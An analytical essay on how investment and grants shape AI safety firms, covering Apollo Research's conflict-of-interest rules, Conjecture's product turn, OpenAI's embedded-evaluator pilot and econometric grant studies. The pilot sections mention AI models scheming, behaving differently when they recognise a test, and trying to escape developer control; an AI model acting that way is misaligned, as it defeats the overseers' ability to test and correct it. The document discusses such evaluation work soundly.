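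With investment, Apollo has so far added a product and continued its research. It is harder to tell whether it does more research than it would have done as a non-profit. Donations to AI safety have grown so quickly since 2024 that Apollo might also have expanded on donations alone, perhaps without its managers having to divide their time.

### Conjecture's turn to products

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, former GitHub chief Nat Friedman, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture grew from four people to at least 22, with most of the new staff joining in 2022. Assuming each person cost $150,000 a year, a team of 22 would have cost $3.3 million a year. Conjecture's $10 million in funding would then have lasted about three years, or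 less after paying for computing.

At first Conjecture operated like a research laboratory. Its staff published early results on how language models represent ideas internally and an influential essay arguing that they simulate many different characters. The company adopted a strict policy on keeping dangerous findings secret and ran a programme to train independent researchers.

In November 2022 Conjecture changed its agenda to cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in recognisably human ways. Early in 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription tool. Outside critics estimated that about a third of the staff were then working on products. The tool had no obvious connection to alignment, so it could help only by earning money for research or teaching the team to build products.

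Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the company changed its agenda. One of them, Lee Sharkey, co-founded Apollo, so some of the expertise that investors had paid for moved to a donor-funded group. A comparison of Conjecture's publications alone would not show this move.

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long attack on the company. They thought all its research amounted to less than a single workshop paper. They also argued that it had hired too quickly and had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. They understood that the founders held most of the votes and venture investors owned about a third of the company. They proposed a stronger safeguard than Apollo's mission seats. If investment passed a set amount, or if AGI seemed close, voting control would move to a board of outside advisers, while the investors kept their financial stake.

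Conjecture called the article a "hit piece" that criticised strategies the company had already abandoned. It agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had said so publicly. But it rejected the idea that investors were the main danger, arguing that the leading AI companies were building superintelligence because they wanted to and would have done so without market pressure.

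Readers disagreed about the investors too. One defended short, speculative projects, arguing that most are supposed to fail, and objected that the critics hadn't asked the investors what they wanted. Another thought it reasonable to assume that venture investors want profits unless someone shows otherwise. The second reader's assumption is the better starting point, but it doesn't show that the investors demanded a transcription tool.

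If the critics were right about the order of events, Conjecture turned to products partly because it could not raise enough money for research. They believed that it had first tried to raise a later round from investors sympathetic to safety, so that it could be mainly an alignment research organisation, and that it concentrated on ordinary venture investors only after that attempt largely failed. FTX's collapse, in the same month that the research agenda changed, also hurt several sources of safety funding at once.

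The critics' account covers only Conjecture's first 18 months or so and relies partly on private conversations. It can't show whether cognitive emulation eventually worked or whether product income later paid for research. Apollo also had better timing than Conjecture, which started before ChatGPT made most businesses think about AI. By 2026 companies were using coding agents widely, so Apollo could sell something close to its research.

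### Apollo's rules on conflicts of interest

Apollo wants the developers it tests to pay for the work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the conversion, argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they would in older industries. It sets four rules. Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the result of a test. It won't take grants or investment from an organisation it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must not take part in tests of that developer. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

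These rules address the crudest conflicts of interest by stopping a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report or quietly becoming a shareholder. But a tester paid the same fee whatever it finds may still worry about losing the next contract. OpenAI has often partnered with Apollo. After the two worked together on scheming in 2025, OpenAI announced in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that it had renewed the partnership. Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and an OpenAI co-founder, which is a strange way for an independent tester to advertise, even if the praise is sincere.

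Money can also reach Apollo indirectly. It has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and three other large developers help fund. The published rule doesn't specify whether a grant from a shared fund counts as money from those developers. It also doesn't cover an investor in Apollo that owns part of a company Apollo tests.

A takeover would raise a harder problem. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, an American interpretability company, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Apollo's rule would stop it from taking investment from OpenAI, but in a takeover the buyer pays the shareholders, not the firm. For investors who need a large sale, the most likely buyers may be the companies Apollo tests.

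Apollo's product creates a conflict of interest that the four rules don't address directly. Apollo's current work at OpenAI includes assessing whether the developer could detect a model that was working against it. Apollo also sells monitoring for AI agents. A finding that a developer's own safeguards are weak could help sell that product, but a harsh report could lose Apollo a partner or a customer. These opposing incentives won't necessarily cancel out. Since 2002, after Enron collapsed, American law has barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. Enron's auditor had earned more from such services than from the audit. Apollo has a separate product team, but this helps only if that team doesn't share targets or customer information with the team that does the assessments.

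### Dependence on access

Apollo could replace a lost customer, but not lost access to a developer's unreleased models. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests for risks including scheming and deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, because a dangerous model might already have caused harm inside the company by then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures rather than on the model, and models behave differently when they recognise a test. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

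On 16 November, Apollo announced a four-month pilot that places its evaluators inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to escape the company's control. It is examining whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

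Apollo negotiated some protection for its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect what they can judge. It can't publish anything it learned only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

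Other safety researchers thought the access was too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have noticed a problem and don't want to tell their boss. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

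Apollo has complained too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible evaluation of this kind. This is decent evidence that a firm with investors can publicly criticise an important partner. However, it is harder to publish a finding that could delay a valuable model, and Apollo hasn't yet had to show whether it would.

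OpenAI also chose three other groups, and their experience suggests that Apollo's investors did not cause the restrictions. METR, a non-profit, agreed to examine a single large training run in its first phase. Transluce, another non-profit, took on a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It, too, said that it had less access than an employee.

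OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite and what they may see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. A regulator could help by assigning testers and charging developers for them, much as the Financial Conduct Authority used industry fees to pay for Advai's help. The tester would then not depend on the company it examines for its fee or its access. Until a government requires this, testers will need developers' permission, however good their own internal rules are.

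### When Apollo's safeguards will face a test

The first real evidence should come from the two OpenAI reports. The pilot is due to end around mid-March 2027. If the reports contain serious criticism, it will then matter whether OpenAI invites Apollo back. If they contain none, readers will need to know how much Apollo could examine before they find that reassuring.

Apollo's next sale of shares will test the mission seats harder. It would come in 2028 if Apollo follows the common pattern of raising a larger round about two years after the first. New investors often ask for a board seat, and with four or five directors Kokotajlo's share of the votes would shrink. They might also ask Apollo to remove the mission seats or cut research that doesn't help the product. Outsiders could judge the result better if Apollo published how many people work on research and on the product each year, and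 how much of the research depends on gifts.

The conflict between the mission and the shareholders may be sharpest when investors want to sell. If Apollo's investors wait almost seven years, the recent British average, they will sell around the end of 2032. Ten months of continued research is weak evidence of how the company will behave then. Even if half of all safety groups that took investment dropped their research within a year, any one of them, including Apollo, would have an even chance of still doing it.

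## Whether money changes firms or firms choose their money

Nobody can observe what Apollo would have done without investors, and studying more firms wouldn't by itself show whether investors change firms or firms choose investors who suit them. To find out, researchers need to compare firms that were alike until only some of them got the money.

Grant competitions happen to produce similar firms, some funded and some not. Suppose ten firms apply, assessors rank them, and the budget covers two. The top firm is probably much better than the bottom one, so comparing those two would credit the grant with a difference that already existed. But second and third place may be only one mark apart. If the second firm raises more investment than the third over the next three years, that could be luck, but if the last winner tends to do better than the first loser across hundreds of competitions, the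 grant is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It fails if officials can adjust scores so that a favourite wins, and its results apply best to firms near the cutoff.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI assurance firms, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

### American energy grants

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell applied the method to small American firms that competed for energy research grants. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), describes how the competitions worked. Officials at the US energy department ranked about ten applicants in a typical competition, and fewer than two won. A separate office decided how many grants to award, so the officials didn't know where the cutoff would fall. The data cover 7,436 firms that applied between 1983 and 2013, with rankings from 1995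 onwards.

A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The effect was largest for the youngest firms, and it was larger in new markets such as solar and wind than in coal and gas. Howell thinks the winners used the money to build prototypes, which let investors see that the technology worked. The grant probably didn't attract investors by signalling that a firm was good. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so a sensible investor would have learned little from them.

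British assurance firms are also young, and investors find their technology hard to judge, so a small early grant could help them too. But a prototype may persuade investors less in assurance than in energy. An investor can see whether a wave generator produces electricity, but may have no way of knowing what a test for deceptive AI missed. The American winners also got the whole sum at once and didn't have to add their own money, unlike most firms with an Innovate UK grant. On the other hand, government endorsement might matter more in Britain than Howell's results suggest, because many assurance firms sell to hospitals and banks, and cautious buyers in regulated industries may care about a government award even if venture funds don't.

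The study can't show whether money changes a firm's work. Howell's later report for the energy department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), estimated that the first grant raised firms' employment by about 19% and their revenue by 15%. But Howell couldn't see how firms spent the grant or what technology their new patents covered, so these figures don't distinguish firms that grew by dropping their research from firms that grew by expanding it.

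The second stage of the same programme offers better evidence that firms choose their money. Winners of a first grant could apply for up to $1 million more. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER overview of this research, reports that almost 40% didn't apply and that a disproportionate number of those had venture capital. The rules barred applicants from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors, and Howell thinks this deterred venture-backed firms. Someone who studied only the firms with second grants would find that they stuck to their plans and might credit the grant, when the firms most likely to change direction hadn't applied. Innovate UK and the AI Security Institute also tie their grants to agreed projects, so their winners may also be firms that were already less likely to change direction.

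### Open and specified calls at the US Air Force

In its programme for small firms, the US Air Force traditionally asked for specific products, such as a replacement for a silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open calls, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in both kinds of call. Its main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

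Winning an open call raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital by about 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a specified call had no positive effect on any of these, although its awards were $150,000, compared with $50,000 for open calls. Winners of specified calls became more likely to win further small awards from the same programme, though the evidence for this is weaker.

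That last result is the closest either American study comes to showing that funding steers firms. Firms that were much alike when they applied came to rely on different customers because some had won a specified contract. But the result shows where their income came from, not what they researched. A British testing firm that depends on themed defence competitions could get stuck in the same way, becoming good at winning them without finding other customers.

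Open calls might have done better only because they attracted better firms. About 10% of their applicants already had venture capital, against 2% in the specified calls. Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified call before applying to an open one. Among these firms, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points, so the type of call seems to matter whoever applies. The effect on venture capital was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for the firms' age, size and technology. An open call may therefore attract investors only to firms that they might have backed anyway.

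The study names the open call run by DASA, the former British defence accelerator, as a similar scheme. Advai's progress from DASA projects to larger defence contracts fits the American pattern, but it is only one example. The American awards were also valuable because they could lead to very large orders. Anduril, which makes military technology, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Investors know that a British assurance firm can't expect orders on that scale from the Ministry of Defence.

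Assurance may also need more specification than other technology. A firm that tests military AI has to produce the evidence the ministry's rules require, so it can't decide for itself what counts as safe. It could still propose a new way of getting that evidence, and an open call would probably help with this.

### How far simple comparisons exaggerate

British agencies have often compared firms that got public money with firms that didn't. Cowling, Wilson and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 59,000 grants in *The Contribution of Innovate UK to UK Firm Growth and Performance* and found that funded companies innovated more, grew more and attracted more equity. UKRI's *Spinouts twice as likely to succeed with funding agency support* links better results to funding from both Innovate UK and the British Business Bank. Both bodies try to pick promising companies, so some would have done well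 without the money.

The research company Ipsos measured how large that error can be. It evaluated Smart Grants, a general Innovate UK programme that gave £531 million to 1,688 projects between 2019 and 2025. Ipsos' *Smart Grants Programme Evaluation* (2026) estimates the effect of one grant in several ways:

| Winners compared with | R&D spending | Employees | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | +28% | +26% | +39% |
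| All rejected applicants, allowing for changes that affected every firm | +16% | +17% | +20% |
| Rejected applicants with high scores | +8% | +5% | +7% |
| Firms that won later | +7% | +4% | +6% |

The simplest comparison overstated the effect of a grant on research spending about fourfold and on turnover about sixfold. Part of the error came from ignoring events that affected every firm, such as a good year for raising money, and much of the rest from comparing grant winners with weak applicants. On the most careful estimates, a firm that would have spent £500,000 a year on research spent about £35,000 to £40,000 more because of the grant.

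Ipsos counted any rejected application that scored above 70 as a high scorer, a much wider group than firms just below the funding cutoff. The result for digital and technology firms, the group nearest to assurance, was similar to the average. Ipsos found no clear effect on defence firms, but it had at most 42 observations of them, far too few to conclude that grants don't work in defence.

*Examining the Innovation Funding Lifecycle* (Bignone, Salter and Baruffaldi, 2026) used a method closer to the American one. It analysed applications to Innovate UK from 2017 to 2024, with particular attention to startups and new AI companies. Each £1 of public funding was associated with about £1.68 of extra private venture funding, and funded startups raised 5.9 times as much on average as comparable unfunded ones.

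Ipsos put the effect on total equity investment at only 8% to 10%. The two results differ partly because Ipsos included larger, older companies and counted money they had raised before the grant. A first venture round can multiply a startup's total investment but barely change an established firm's. Even so, the estimates are too far apart to promise an assurance startup a particular return on its grant.

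Bignone and colleagues also found no clear effect of grants on publications, open-source software or the hiring of research staff, and these results matter more for safety research. Any effects may have been too small or too varied to detect, but the visible change was in private finance. This makes it harder to sort firms by their source of money. Mindgard, for example, had public support before its large venture rounds.

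### When the state buys shares or subsidises investors

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies across several countries and found that those with both government-sponsored and private venture investors raised more than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with only government-sponsored investors. The 2010 working paper with the same title found that companies with a moderate share of government money were more likely to go public or be acquired than purely private ones, while companies with a large share were less likely to.

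That seems to favour the British approach of investing alongside private funds, as the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) does. However, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010) found the better results only for venture firms that governments supported but did not own outright. The government owns NSSIF, so the fund's stakes in private venture funds resemble the successful cases more closely than its direct investments do. The study also doesn't compare companies that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. Private investors may join the state only in companies that already look strong, and the statistical methods the working paper used to look for this bias rest on more assumptions than such a comparison would. The study would also count a small, profitable auditor as a failure if it was never sold.

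The evidence on tax breaks for individual investors is discouraging. Howell and four colleagues studied American tax credits for angel investors, which have the same purpose as Britain's Enterprise Investment Scheme. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18%, but did not appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs. Much of the extra money went to firms with little growth, and some of it came from insiders who would have invested anyway. The relief could work better in Britain, where the rules differ. But even with a tax break, an assurance startup with no growth plan wouldn't gain much from professional investors. One American investor said the "big win" mattered more than offsetting a loss.

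### What investors and sponsors change

*The Interaction Between Product Market and Financing Strategy* (2000), Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri's study of Silicon Valley startups, found a selection effect, in that firms pursuing something new were more likely to get venture capital than firms improving on an existing idea. Venture-backed firms, especially innovative ones, also brought their products to market faster, possibly because investors steered them. Hellmann and Puri's 2002 study found that venture-backed firms were more likely to hire a marketing head and to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, both of which Mindgard has done.

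Hellmann and Puri did not study whether firms dropped research to launch faster. The firms they studied also sold in an unusually strong technology market. If a British compliance startup's customers are waiting for a regulator to publish a standard, the startup may be unable to speed up, however hard its investors push.

The best evidence that a funder can change research comes from universities. Tania Babina, Howell and three colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. According to Howell's NBER overview, these researchers published less, particularly in basic research, and their chance of founding a high-tech startup nearly halved, but their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. These changes happened partly because private sponsors replaced some of the federal money, and companies used detailed contracts to claim results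 that federal grants usually left with the researcher.

The same thing could happen to a British university group that loses an AI Security Institute grant and accepts sponsorship from an AI developer, or to a startup that tests models under a contract giving the customer the results. Venture capital differs because a fund has no claim on a particular paper. The company still has a reason to keep valuable results private, but its founders have more freedom to debate publication than a researcher who has already signed away the results.

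### A test Britain could run

Innovate UK already has most of the records for a British study. For Smart Grants alone, Ipsos worked with 21,782 applications, 1,295 of them successful, and matched 94% of the companies to official business records. The programme has closed to new applications, according to Innovate UK's *Guidance for applying to specific funds*, but past rounds are more useful because enough time has passed to see what the firms did next. Researchers could include more assurance firms by adding the losing bids from the Accelerating trustworthy AI competition.

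Researchers would first read the applications, without seeing who won, and pick out the firms that planned to test, audit, secure or study AI. They would then compare firms just above and just below the funding line in each round. They would need to use each round's actual line, because Innovate UK rejected 1,439 Smart Grant applications that scored 80 or more, and a single pass mark of 70 would count many rejected firms as funded.

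The researchers would then record what kind of work each firm did in the year before it applied and again one, three and five years later, which the studies of grants and growth did not do. They could use papers, public code, product pages and job advertisements, and ask people who didn't know which firms had won to sort the work into categories such as security, compliance and research. Comparing the application with the firm's earlier website would show whether the founders had already changed their plans to suit the funder. Company filings would show later share sales and closures. The researchers should include closed firms, or they would miss any research that ended because a rejected team ran out of money.

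If 30% of both near winners and near losers moved from research to products within three years, the grant probably didn't cause the move, and the whole field may have been moving towards products. If 50% of the winners moved but only 20% of the losers, the grant or the investment it attracted would be a likely cause. Rejected firms often reapply and win later, as Bignone and colleagues found, so the comparison would tend to understate any lasting effect.

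The main obstacle is that there are too few firms. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19%, the effect on venture capital in the energy study, researchers would need about 240 firms on each side of the line. All 84 of DSIT's specialist assurance firms would be too few, even if every one had applied. With 40 on each side, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points, so the study could detect a large change but would miss a modest one. Researchers could run the full statistical test on all AI startups, then examine the assurance firms individually to see whether they fit the pattern.

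Changes in the law are less of a problem. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, the delay hurt both winners and losers in the same round, so it wouldn't create a false difference between them. It could still make one round's results a bad guide to the next.

The scores seem fair enough to use. *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) describes an audit of 34,869 Innovate UK assessments that found little sign of favouritism. But four in five applicants now use generative AI to prepare their bids, so a high score may be less informative about a firm than it used to be. Comparing firms just above and just below the funding line can still work with imprecise scores, as long as nobody can control which side a firm lands on.

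Researchers would need confidential access to the losing applications, which Howell got by becoming an unpaid employee of the energy department. Official bodies have shown some interest in such work. The Innovation Research Caucus (2025) invited proposals to use a government database that links publicly funded projects to companies and publications. UKRI is funding an observatory of new British AI companies and their ties to research, which could supply much of the history.

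The AI Security Institute could run a smaller version for safety research by following the roughly 100 teams that reached the final stage of the Systemic AI Safety Grants or the Alignment Project but won nothing. It could check whether they dropped the proposed work, found another funder or did the work without funding. This would also test the institute's claim that it funds research that would not otherwise happen. Most of the teams work in universities, though, so the results would be weak evidence about startups. Funders in the Alignment Project could also use their own criteria, so there may be no single cutoff for comparing funded and unfunded teams.

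Neither test would isolate the effect of venture capital. A grant makes investment more likely, but it also pays for work directly, so a later change in the firm could come from the grant or the investment. To study investors, researchers would need a fund's list of the companies it nearly backed, with the partners' scores or votes from before the decision. Ordinary funds have little reason to share that, but a safety-minded fund has more reason to, because it can't tell whether its investments reduce AI risk if it looks only at the companies it backed.
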